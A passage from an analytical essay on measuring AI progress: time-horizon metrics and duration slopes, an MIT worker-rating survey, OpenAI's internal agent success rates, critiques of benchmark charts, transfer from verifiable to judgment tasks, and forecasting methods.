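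| Growth of the horizon in one year | 30-fold | 2.3-fold |
| Initial success on six-minute tasks | 67% | 94% |
| Time until success on 40-hour tasks reaches 80% | 3.5 years | 3.5 years |

A client with 40-hour tasks would see the same improvement in both cases, but the horizon grows 30-fold in one and slightly more than doubles in the other. The flat slope also makes the model unreliable on even the shortest realistic tasks. It fails a third of six-minute tasks despite its 40-hour horizon.

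In an extreme case, if *b* and *g* were both 0.02, success on a given task would rise from 50% to 50.5% in a year while the horizon doubled every 3.6 months. Mertens and colleagues warn about this and prefer to measure progress by the change in success on tasks of a given length. With a steep slope (*b* = 4) and *g* = 2, success would instead rise from 50% to 88% in a year, but the horizon would take 7.2 months to double.

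Mertens and colleagues suggest one reason why slopes differ. Suppose a serious mistake at any critical step in a task ruins the result. Success then falls steeply with length if longer tasks have many more dependent steps, as a long debugging job might, and slowly if they don't, as with a report made of separate summaries. The team's estimates don't rely on this explanation.

Errors in task length also flatten the slope. They blur the difference between short and long tasks, but they need not reduce the yearly gain in success. If such errors halved *b* and left *g* unchanged, the horizon would seem to double in half the time. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of METR's task lengths are expert estimates instead of measurements from timed attempts. The survey relied entirely on workers' own reports. Mertens and colleagues calculate that those reports would have to be wrong by a median factor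 of 5.5 to explain the whole difference between 0.27 and 1.08. They consider errors that large implausible, but smaller errors could still explain part of the difference.

### When the ceiling rises faster than the slope

The best work can also improve while typical work stays the same. Suppose two models write memos with an average score of 70, but the standard deviation is 5 for the first model and 8 for the second. The best of 100 memos would score about 82 for the first model and 90 for the second. A report based on the second model's best memo would describe its work as professional quality, although the partner would accept only 3% of its memos.

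Making more attempts has a similar effect, even if the model doesn't change. The best of 10,000 memos from the more consistent model would score about 89, but a partner who spent ten minutes on each would need about 1,700 hours to find it. A program can quickly pick out a correct formal proof from thousands of attempts, so one outstanding result is worth much more on verifiable tasks than on legal memos.

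Graded scores can also stop rising before the work stops improving. Suppose three successive models meet 97%, 98% and 98% of a rubric's criteria, while the partner accepts 30%, 50% and 70% of their memos. The rubric shows a ceiling effect because it covers only the basics.

A lenient grader also shrinks the differences between scores. In one comparison, a model judge for *iOSWorld* gave an average rubric score of 0.83 where human graders gave 0.70. If the judge credited every criterion the humans did, it also credited about 43% of those they considered unmet. With the same leniency, a real rise from 70% to 90% would appear as a rise from 83% to 94%, or 11 points instead of 20.

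A judge that can't follow a legal argument and effectively picks at random would measure no gap between two models, even if senior lawyers clearly preferred one of them.

### Checks for a particular data set

Several explanations can apply at once, but evaluators can test for each of them:

- Grade old and new outputs on a fine scale and plot all the scores. If the whole distribution has moved towards the bar while the pass rate stays near zero, the bar is concealing the gains. Before calling a flat pass rate a stall, work out how many passes a sample of that size should contain.
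- Multiply the success rates of the separate requirements and compare the result with the actual pass rate. A close match suggests independent failures. A much higher pass rate suggests that failures cluster, and a much lower one suggests that requirements conflict.
- Plot the trend for each requirement separately. If one has barely moved, the average is a poor guide to when outputs will start to pass.
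- Report success on tasks of fixed lengths beside the time horizon. Nguyen and Fithian propose plotting each AI's success rate against human time for this purpose. If the horizon has grown tenfold but success on four-hour tasks has risen by only a few points, a flat duration slope is the likely reason.
- Ask experts to compare old and new outputs that received the same rubric score, without telling them which is which. If they clearly prefer the new ones, the rubric is saturated or the grader is too weak.
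- Give every model the same number of attempts, and report the median result as well as the best. If only the best has improved, the model has become more variable or someone has selected a lucky attempt.

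## Two data sets that support both readings

The MIT FutureTech research group has collected more than 60,000 ratings in which workers judged AI answers to tasks from their own occupations. OpenAI has tracked how often AI agents finish the work its researchers give them. Both data sets cover ordinary professional tasks instead of benchmark questions. Both show AI failing often and improving fast, so people who stress either the failures or the improvement can find support in them.

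### How the MIT survey works

Mertens and colleagues started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to select the 11,768 tasks, out of 18,786, on which a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time. GPT-5 then wrote scenarios of about 150 words, each with all the information needed to do the task. For every scenario in the survey, 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 wrote answers of up to 700 words.

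The raters came from Prolific, an online survey recruitment platform, and had at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each confirmed that a scenario was realistic and representative, then rated answers from five models without knowing that AI had written them. They scored each answer from 1 to 9 based on how a hypothetical manager would see it. A 1 means starting from scratch, 4 to 6 means the answer is useful after editing, and 7 to 9 means it is usable unedited. Raters also estimated how long the task would take a person, and the median was 2.75 hours.

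About 43% of the data failed quality checks, and the team discarded and recollected it. The published results cover 6,648 tasks.

| Bar | Answers that pass | Duration slope (per tenfold increase in length) | Time for feasible task length to double | Time for failures to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more: just sufficient | 60% | −0.27 | 2.7 months | 2.2–2.8 years |
| 8 or more: average worker | 49.7% | −0.26 | 2.4 months | 2.3–3.1 years |
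| 9: better than average | 27% | −0.21 | 1.6 months | 3.2–4.5 years |

The pass rates and duration slopes cover all 41 models, including small and old ones. The last two columns cover the best models of each period.

A ceiling reading of the survey depends heavily on how good an answer has to be. A manager who only needs something usable would accept three answers in five, while one who wants better than average work would accept about one in four. Legal work had the lowest share of usable answers, 49.8%, though from only 600 ratings. Computing and mathematics, at 55.6%, did worse than teaching and library work, at 61.0%. This is surprising if AI is strongest where answers are easy to check, but the models had to answer in text and couldn't run code.

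The duration slope is shallow. At a pass rate of 60%, making a task ten times longer lowers the pass rate by only 6.6 percentage points. Newer models improved on older ones by about the same amount in log-odds on short and long tasks, while larger models differed from smaller ones mainly on short tasks. Mertens and colleagues call the broad improvement over time a "rising tide". They contrast it with "crashing waves", in which AI goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on one group of tasks after another.

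### The same gain in months and in years

The table's last two columns come from the same yearly gain in log-odds, but feasible task length doubles in under three months and the failure rate takes more than two years to halve.

On tasks that take a person 1.5 hours, the best models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. In log-odds, that is a rise from about 0.41 to 0.85, or about 0.35 a year. A doubling time of 2.7 months and a duration slope of 0.27 give almost the same figure, 0.36. Combining the halving times with the reported yearly gains of 7.9 to 10 percentage points gives slightly more, about 0.42. The best models probably have a somewhat steeper duration slope than the full set of 41, which would explain the difference. The yearly gain is therefore roughly 0.4.

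If that gain continued for two and a half years, success on 1.5-hour tasks would rise from 60% to 80%, halving the failure rate. Over the same period, the task length at which models succeed 60% of the time would double 11 times, from 1.5 hours to more than 3,000 hours. That length is well outside the data, since hardly any tasks in the survey took longer than five days. The growth is so extreme because the duration slope is flat.

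For the same reason, the best models' 80% horizon never exceeded about five minutes during the period.

Mertens and colleagues write that progress was "even faster" at the stricter bars. Task length did double faster there, but failures took longer to halve. The log-odds gain was probably somewhat larger there too, about 0.47 a year at the top bar if the slope in the table applies. But the same gain removes a smaller share of failures when most answers fail. Adding 0.4 to the log-odds cuts failures by 23% when the pass rate is 60%, but by only 12% when it is 27%.

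### What the survey leaves out

The survey excludes tasks for which GPT-4 predicted that a language model would be little or no help, and tasks that need files, software or several rounds of conversation. A lawyer writing a memo for a real client might spend most of a day finding out what happened and which documents exist, but a scenario written by GPT-5 supplies that information in a paragraph. If raters included such preparation in their time estimates, some of the "long" tasks were already short when a model received them, which would flatten the duration slope.

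The word limit could have had the opposite effect by hurting answers to long tasks that needed more space. It probably mattered little, because 84% of answers were under 600 words.

The manager is hypothetical too. Nobody sent the memo or followed the plan, so a plausible answer with a hidden mistake could easily get a 7. Most of these problems make AI look closer to the professional bar than it is. They distort the trend less, provided raters were equally lenient with old and new models. It helps that the same person rated all five answers to a scenario. But the trend covers only five quarters, and its newest model is from August 2025.

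### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's data avoid several of these problems because the tasks are real and the person who set each one wanted the result. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gave success rates from January to July. A follow-up with the same main title, published that November, extended the series to October.

| Estimated human time | March | October | Gain in log-odds |
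|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 1.05 |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 1.28 |

On a ceiling reading, agents still fail at more than half of the tasks in each group. On a slope reading, success doubled in seven months on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones. That is a gain of about 2 in log-odds a year, around five times the rate in the MIT survey. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's agents can run code and correct their own mistakes, the models are a year newer, and researchers choose which tasks to give them.

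For the September report, OpenAI measured both the length of a task and its outcome indirectly. It grouped tasks by an estimate of how long a person would take, and used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that examines records of the work, to judge whether each task had succeeded. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and any point on the chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes is sensible for accuracy, but it skews the data towards checkable work. A classifier can determine whether a training run started but would struggle to judge whether a proposed experiment was worth running, so tasks like proposing experiments are the most likely to be excluded. Researchers also rarely delegated such tasks, since high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

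The September series included tasks in which a researcher had stepped in. Over half of the successful 4–8-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. The November figures are for tasks that agents completed on their own, and OpenAI had updated its method by then, so joining the two series would be a mistake.

### Success by kind of work

The averages hide large differences. OpenAI gives three of the rates below, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports the other two from the same release.

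| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds rates for broader categories from August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

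Agents did worst on some of the coding tasks, although code is supposed to be the easiest work to check. One explanation is that faulty code breaks something and gets recorded as a failure, while a slightly wrong answer to a technical question may never be noticed. The coding tasks may also be longer or harder. The table can't separate these explanations.

With differences this large, the average can change even if the agents don't. Suppose agents always succeed on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks. If monitoring grows from 10% of the work to 40%, the average rises from 30% to 47%. Something like this may have happened, since OpenAI reported in September that its researchers' use of agents had grown notably for technical help and for monitoring runs, both of which agents do well. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de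 las tareas de investigación* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that changes in delegation may explain part of the rise.

The measured improvement could also understate the true one, because researchers may hand over harder tasks of the same length as they come to trust the agents.

The agents can be useful even though they succeed less than half the time. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. In a separate survey, researchers said what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in another question, 40% of its headcount. The questions were hypothetical, and the respondents work for the company that makes the agents. Still, it makes sense to value an agent that fails half the time if starting it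 takes a minute and its failures are easy to spot.

### Naam's case against the benchmark horizons

In November 2026, the technologist Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, used OpenAI's data to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress badly overstate what AI can do in real work. He calculated that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long. For Google, which published a similar chart when it released Gemini Argon, his figure was about nine minutes.

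Naam compared these figures with benchmark horizons. METR's highest 80% horizon on his chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. He estimated horizons for later models from their scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, using a rule of thumb that five points equal one doubling. The resulting estimates are roughly nine hours, which is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure, and six hours, which is 41 times Google's. According to Naam, the original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast of very rapid automation, overshoots the real-world figures by more than 100 times.

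He also says that from June to October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than either the scenario or the METR trend would predict, so the gap is widening.

Naam's 16 minutes is already higher than the figure OpenAI's data give directly, because he allowed for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. The correction is fair, since no agent could have succeeded at some of these tasks.

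### What changes at 80%

The published rates for March and October can be used to roughly check Naam's numbers. With 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two groups on a logarithmic scale, a straight line through the log-odds of success at those lengths gives a horizon for any success rate.

| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes (34–66) | 2 hours 13 minutes (1:57–2:26) | 2.6-fold |
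| 80% horizon | 13 minutes (6–21) | 16 minutes (9–25) | 1.3-fold |

The ranges in brackets show how the estimates change if one of the two success rates is one percentage point higher and the other one point lower. The October figure at 80% matches Naam's adjusted one, but with ranges this wide the match means little. Two groups of tasks lasting hours are a poor basis for estimating success on 16-minute tasks. Success rates for shorter tasks, of the kind OpenAI charted in September, would give a much better estimate of the 80% horizon.

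Over the seven months of data, the horizon at a 50% success rate grew in every combination within these ranges, by a factor of 1.8 to 4.2. The central estimate is a doubling every five months, close to the recent METR trend of about four months. At an 80% success rate, the central estimate is a doubling every 19 months, but the ranges allow anything from a fall by half to a fourfold rise. Progress at that success rate may therefore have nearly stalled over the same period.

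This happens because the fitted line became flatter. Each doubling of task length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.69 in March and by 0.46 in October. Agents gained more on long tasks than on short ones, so the 80% point, which lies among the short tasks, barely moved. Ambiguous requests and broken tools may be part of the reason, since they make agents fail some short tasks however good the models get. METR's own data don't show this difference in growth. In *Against the METR graph*, a critique of the benchmark, Nathan Witkin observes that METR's 80% horizons are much shorter than its 50% horizons but improve at a similar rate.

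There is a good practical reason to prefer 80% anyway. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls 50% "a low bar" and points out that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. A law firm could hardly hand over memos to a system that gets half of them wrong. But as the required success rate rises, the horizon becomes less informative about long tasks. On the October line, the 95% horizon is under two minutes, and few researchers would bother to delegate a two-minute task. For someone deciding whether to delegate a four-hour job, the success rate on four-hour jobs is more useful than either horizon.

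### The gap in level

Naam's main claim about level holds up under most of these checks. Impossible tasks can't explain a 33-fold gap. If the benchmark estimate applied to OpenAI's work, agents should succeed on at least 80% of tasks that take four to eight hours, but they succeeded on 35%. For that 35% to be 80% of the possible tasks, 56% of the tasks researchers requested in this group would have to be impossible.

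Even a smaller share of impossible tasks would change the 16-minute estimate, though. If 10% of tasks were impossible, an agent that succeeded on 80% of the rest would have a raw success rate of 72%. The October line reaches that rate at 32 minutes, so the horizon would be 32 minutes instead of 16. With 20% impossible, it would be 56 minutes. Naam says that this uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions, and that seems right for the size of the gap. Giving human engineers a sample of the same tasks would show how many are possible.

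The gap isn't limited to the 80% bar either. GPT-6 Astra can reportedly finish tasks about a working week long on METR's newer suite. If that is a 50% horizon, it is about 18 times the two hours and 13 minutes in the table.

A large part of the gap may come from how people count the hours. METR times skilled people who are new to a task, and Naam reports estimates that an expert in the field could be as much as ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the project, OpenAI might count one hour for a task that METR would count as ten. The full tenfold correction would shrink the gaps of 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4. Naam acknowledges the difference but replies that the gaps are "not a mere ten-fold". That is true, but a factor of ten is about two thirds of a factor of 33 on a logarithmic scale, so his conclusion that the charts are "wrong" about the real world is too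 strong. The charts may be roughly right about how hard a task AI can do and still mislead an employer who reads the hours as those of experienced staff.

The benchmark side of the comparison is also uncertain. The gap with OpenAI is 15-fold against METR's measured four hours, and the rest of the gap comes from the rule of thumb about index points. Newer models probably have longer horizons, but how much longer is unknown. Lee quotes METR's David Rein on the organisation's recent estimates: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

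The rest of the gap probably reflects real differences between the tasks. Witkin lists several that METR acknowledges. METR's tasks need automatic scoring, which leaves less room for judgment, and they seldom involve other agents, scarce resources or mistakes with serious consequences, all of which OpenAI's researchers deal with.

### The dispute over rate

The evidence that progress is slower in real work is much weaker. Google has published figures for only one period, so its data have no trend. Naam's trend for OpenAI covers four months at a success rate that is hard to estimate, and changes in delegation could have raised or lowered it. Progress also does not look slow over the longer period from March to October, when success on tasks of fixed length rose by 22 to 23 percentage points.

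People often answer sceptics by citing benchmarks. The writer Hanania finds an earlier chart of Naam's a useful warning about such graphs, but he quotes a critic who argues that METR's horizons, the Epoch index and a benchmark of AI research engineering all show rapid exponential growth, and that extrapolating them suggests very short timelines. Several benchmarks rising together are decent evidence that models are improving quickly. They can't show that an hour on a benchmark equals an hour at work, so the reply addresses Naam's claim about rate but not his claim about level.

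If benchmarks and real work improve at the same rate, the gap in level only delays progress on real work. Naam accepts that steady exponential growth would close even a 100-fold gap in seven doublings. A 33-fold gap would take about five doublings, or about 20 months if horizons double every four months. At the 19-month doubling time that the rough line gives for the 80% horizon, it would take nearly eight years.

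OpenAI could narrow this range without waiting for more months of data. It could save a sample of the tasks that researchers delegated in March and give the same tasks to each new model, so that researchers' choices about what to delegate would no longer affect the trend. People who don't know which model did the work would judge the results. The sample would need plenty of tasks under an hour, because the two horizons differ most on those.

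## Whether progress on checkable tasks carries over to judgment

Whether AI improves as quickly at real work as it does on benchmarks depends partly on how far training on verifiable tasks helps with work that no program can check, such as legal memos and research proposals.

### Three hypotheses

Performance on hard-to-verify work could start lower than performance on checkable work but improve at the same rate. This would happen if training on code and mathematics mostly built general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, that are also needed to write a memo. Performance could improve more slowly if only part of what a model learns carries over. Or it could level off at a lower level if judgment requires something that practice on checkable problems never teaches, such as a sense of which research questions are worth years of effort.

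In a hypothetical example, 50% of a model's code and 12% of its legal memos are acceptable at first. The log-odds that its code is acceptable then rise by 1 each year.

| Year | Code | Memos: same rate | Memos: half the rate | Memos: lower plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 18% | 22% |
| 2 | 88% | 50% | 27% | 29% |
| 3 | 95% | 73% | 38% | 33% |
| 4 | 98% | 88% | 50% | 35% |

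In the last column, memos at first improve as fast as code and then level off towards 38%.

By the second year, the same-rate hypothesis is easy to tell from the other two, whose predictions still differ by only two percentage points. A firm that tested 100 memos would have a standard error of more than four points, so it couldn't tell slower progress from an approaching plateau. The difference becomes clear only in the fourth year.

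Comparing gains in percentage points would be misleading here. In the same-rate column, memos seem to improve more slowly than code in the first year (15 points against 23) but faster in the last (15 against 3). A safer comparison is the lag, the time between code reaching a given pass rate and memos reaching it. If code had been improving at the same rate before year 0, the same-rate memos would be two years behind at every level. Memos improving at half the rate would reach 27% three years after code and 50% four years after. Memos with the lower plateau would never reach 50%. The lag is only meaningful if the standards are comparable, for example if human lawyers and programmers pass their own fields' tests equally often.

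A record of rejected work is consistent with all three hypotheses. Work can improve and still be rejected, as *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* argues, but repeated rejections don't show that it has improved.

### Anthropic and Ord

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) treats checkable and fuzzier skills as improving together, which is close to the first hypothesis. The philosopher Toby Ord replied that the transfer from checkable to fuzzier skills is weaker, and that the plateau for fuzzier skills is probably lower. Either claim could be true without the other, since weak transfer would slow progress on judgment but not necessarily stop it, and a plateau could follow several years of strong transfer.

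Evidence about how agents fail bears on the disagreement. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, read the records of 31 failed attempts by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, one of the first models trained with RLVR.

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Mistakes in reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
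| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

The drop in repeated failed actions favours Anthropic's view, because an assistant that changes course after a fruitless search is also better at preparing a memo. The rows for planning and giving up are less encouraging, although o1 succeeded at more tasks, so its failures came from harder ones. Kwa and colleagues also noticed that agents still struggled where feedback was unclear or where they had to find relevant information themselves, and a lawyer starting a new client's case faces both difficulties.

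The two models differ in much more than RLVR, so the table can't show which training produced the improvement. It does suggest that whether progress carries over depends on the kind of judgment. The ability to recover from a mistake may transfer well from code, but knowing when to persist with an ambitious plan may not. In the shadow evaluations of 2026, agents did the engineering without help but abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours.

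### Acceleration on checkable tasks

The case for slower progress on judgment is stronger if progress on checkable tasks has recently sped up and progress on other tasks hasn't. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures: Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2. WeirdML V2 is a set of machine learning problems that models solve by writing code.

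Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well the curve predicted later results, then added another observation and repeated the process. The main comparison used predictions up to six months ahead, which makes it harder for a flexible curve to rank first just by fitting noise.

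Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best predictions across them came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI doesn't claim to know the exact growth rate.

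Epoch AI cautions that these three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where correct answers are easy to check and laboratories have deliberately tried to improve. Progress may not have sped up as much on harder-to-verify tasks, such as those that require judgment. If it continued at the older rate, AI would need two or three years to improve as much on those tasks as it does on checkable ones in a year.

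The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, complicates this account because a single straight line fitted its results best, even though a program can score it automatically. Models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on these conditions. WeirdML V2 also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed an acceleration. But if Epoch AI's explanation is right, faster progress depends on what developers choose to train on as well as on whether a task can be checked.

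The acceleration on the other three measures doesn't have to come from RLVR either. Reasoning models also use more computing power to answer each question, and Epoch AI notes that several such changes arrived within a few months. The extra computing power could help a model write a legal memo even if training on mathematics doesn't.

METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic nearly doubled is also limited to easily verified tasks. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which one of its co-founders called proprietary, so outsiders can't check how much the finding depends on the choice of tests.

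### METR's test of messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues tested whether progress was slower on tasks that resembled real work. They scored about 100 of METR's longer tasks against 16 "messiness" factors, including whether a task was novel, had limited resources or took place in a changing environment. They then compared AI agents' results on the messier and cleaner halves.

After accounting for task length, models did worse on messier tasks. But performance improved at similar rates on the messier and less messy halves of the tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. Witkin stresses that no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half, and thinks METR should have made this its headline result. He has a good point about the level of performance, but the trends matter more for choosing among the three hypotheses, and they favour the same rate of progress from a lower start.

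These results are weaker evidence about judgment than about messiness, because a program scored every task, including the messy ones. A task can be novel and involve limited resources and still have an automatic test, but nobody has such a test for a research proposal.

The test also came early, since its newest models date from early 2025 and o1 had appeared only in September 2024. If RLVR makes checkable skills improve faster than other skills, most of the divergence would have come later. With roughly 50 tasks in each half, a modest difference in trend would also have been hard to detect. Kwa and colleagues say that progress could still be meaningfully slower on the tasks needed to automate a software engineer's job.

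The same paper reports how agents did on a small number of METR's own coding issues. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix these as the code's maintainers did, and the agents' results matched what the contractors' times would predict. A fair part of AI's lower starting point on real work may therefore come from missing background knowledge rather than poor judgment. If this 5- to 18-fold difference stayed constant and time horizons doubled every four months, it would amount to a lag of about 9 to 17 months.

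Another comparison shows faster progress on well-specified tasks, but the difference may come from how task lengths were estimated. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled in about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. The SWE-bench task lengths were estimates for people who already knew the code. Kwa and colleagues suspect these estimates were especially low for the easier tasks, which would make older models look weaker and exaggerate the growth.

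METR's later study of code patches came closer to testing judgment, because automatic tests and human maintainers assessed the same work. It found weak evidence that the maintainers' acceptance rate rose more slowly than the test pass rate. This slightly favours slower progress on judgment, but is also compatible with no difference.

### Which features of a task matter

Another way to test the hypotheses is to ask which features make tasks easier for AI than expected for their length. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that agents do best on software tasks that are easy to verify and need little original thinking. METR has offered two possible reasons for agents' stronger results on MirrorCode, another set of coding tasks. Those tasks have precise specifications that an agent can check its work against, and companies may already train on similar ones.

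The two reasons lead to different expectations. If precise specifications help because an agent can test its work as it goes, an agent writing a legal memo will be at a disadvantage no matter how much training it has had. If familiarity matters more, developers could improve the memos by training the agent on similar work, if they had a way to reward it.

*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tested several hypotheses about AI's strengths using METR's data and found little or no support for any of them. The essay attributes this mostly to limitations of the analysis and data, but also treats it as moderate evidence that simple, objective properties of tasks don't explain AI's strengths well. For verifiability, the limitations seem to be the more important explanation. METR scores its tasks automatically, so they vary too little in how easily a program can check them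 to reveal much about the effect of verifiability.

Results from real work don't divide neatly by checkability either. In OpenAI's internal data, agents were much better at monitoring training runs than at some kinds of coding. Anyone comparing code with legal memos therefore has to consider task length, background knowledge and the amount of relevant training as well as checkability.

### METR's judgment tasks

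METR's capability update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, included work that people have to judge. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR researchers scored. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. The first task tests whether a model can produce good work, and the second tests whether it can recognise good work.

Newsroom America, summarising coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. METR's researchers are the kind of people who would use such evaluations, so this is close to a test against a professional standard. But the strength of the result depends on how many evaluations they scored, which the article doesn't give. At 95% confidence, the true share of useful evaluations could be as high as 26% if they scored 10, but no higher than about 3% if they scored 100.

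The same article reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on the task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The article doesn't define the bar. If it means usefulness, this result is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful. The bar may have been lower. For instance, a researcher might think a design is sound enough to discuss but not worth running. Without a definition, "borderline above the bar" shouldn't count as evidence that AI can already design evaluations METR would use.

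If the scoring was consistent, the designs improved over the year, which is evidence against a plateau as low as the previous year's level. But two verbal grades don't show how large the improvement was, so they don't indicate whether progress was as fast as on checkable tasks or slower. The improvement also can't be compared directly with the reported 3.6-month doubling time for horizons on METR's newer suite, which is in a different unit. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

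Models did worse than people at scoring the philosophical arguments. Scoring an argument is usually much quicker than writing a good one, so the length of the task can't explain this weakness. A model that can't recognise a good argument is also a poor source of rewards for training models to write one. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, one of the researchers behind the shadow evaluations, said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks and welcomed the more creative tests.

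### Training with rubrics and model judges

All three hypotheses describe what happens under present training methods. Developers could change the outcome by using rubrics to reward hard-to-verify work directly.

In a typical version, the model writes several answers to the same request. A model judge grades each answer against a rubric and adds up the points, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The procedure resembles RLVR, except that the score comes from a judge instead of a test.

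The judge only has to rank the attempts correctly, not determine which ones meet a professional standard. This is encouraging, because the Center for AI Safety's judge ranked agents well on freelance projects even though it passed far too much of their work. But training compares several attempts by the same model, which are often closer in quality than the work of different agents and so harder to rank.

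Random mistakes by the judge mainly make progress slower or more expensive, because developers can compensate for them with more comparisons. Suppose training repeatedly takes two attempts and reinforces the one the judge prefers. If the judge picks the wrong one with probability *e*, regardless of how much the attempts differ in quality, the average improvement per comparison is 1 − 2*e* times what a perfect judge would give. The automated grader for GDPval had an error rate of roughly 25% under the simple assumptions used earlier, which would halve the improvement. The human experts' error rate of about 18% would reduce it to 64% of what a perfect judge would give.

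Consistent mistakes are more serious because extra comparisons don't cancel them out. Suppose a memo is acceptable only if it meets every item on a rubric and also gives sound advice on whether to settle, which the rubric doesn't cover. The model meets the whole rubric 30% of the time and gives sound advice 40% of the time. If the two are independent, 12% of its memos are acceptable. Training could get the model to meet the rubric every time, but if the advice didn't improve, the share of acceptable memos would rise only to 40%, a little more than triple.

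A firm tracking these memos would see rapid gains at first and might conclude that RLVR-like progress had reached legal work. The rubric scores would keep rising to 100%, so the firm could not use them to foresee the plateau.

The plateau would rise if the judge improved. A more capable model might notice bad advice that no rubric item covers, and developers could then use its verdicts to train the next model. This would work only if skill at judging also carries over from checkable tasks, and METR's result on philosophical arguments suggests that it hasn't yet done so fully. Developers could also ask experts to correct the judge on the cases where it is weakest. But they would then have to pay for much of the expert time that rubrics were meant to save, and experts often disagree about those cases.

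## Forecasting when AI reaches professional level

A forecaster who takes the ceiling reading lists what the models' current work lacks and judges how hard each gap will be to close. One who takes the slope reading divides the distance to the professional bar by the rate of gain. For legal memos, the first forecaster might say that models can't get the facts out of a client or tell when a settlement offer is too low, and that nobody knows how to train either skill. The second might say that the memos score 15 points below the professional bar and gain 10 with each release.

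### What each method has to assume

A ceiling forecast needs a complete list of gaps, but people mostly notice the faults that matter today. In METR's study of code patches, a newer model passed many tests that an older one had failed, but fell short on code quality. Someone forecasting from the older model's failures might have left code quality off the list and predicted too early a date.

The opposite mistake is to treat every gap as a separate problem. Suppose a memo-writing system lacks three abilities and has a 50% chance of gaining each within three years. The chance that it gains all three by then is 12.5% if they develop independently, but 50% if one general improvement would bring all of them.

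To forecast from a slope, we need a scale on which progress is steady, and we need to know where the professional bar lies on that scale. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, had trouble placing the bar for its "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The group's first model used METR's time horizons to estimate when this milestone would arrive. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to it, or whether any finite horizon does.

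Requiring a horizon of three working years instead of one adds 1.6 doublings. This delays the forecast date by about six months if horizons double every four months, and by about eleven if they double every seven.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they track uplift minus 1, which doubles when uplift goes from 1.5 to 2 and again when it goes from 2 to 3. Uplift is closer to real work than a benchmark is, but the forecaster still has to decide how much uplift amounts to full automation.

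### Three curves through the same two points

OpenAI's agents succeeded on 23% of its researchers' 2–4-hour tasks in March 2026 and on 46% in October. Their log-odds of success rose from −1.21 to −0.16, or 0.15 a month. If that rate held, the agents would reach 80% (a log-odds of 1.39) in about 10 more months and 95% (2.94) in about 21.

Other curves fit the same two points. Success might rise by the same number of percentage points each month, or it might level off. A simple curve that levels off at 60% is

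success = 60% × σ(*x*)

where σ is the logistic function and *x* rises steadily, from −0.48 in March to 1.19 in October.

| Curve | October 2026 | May 2027 | December 2027 | July 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
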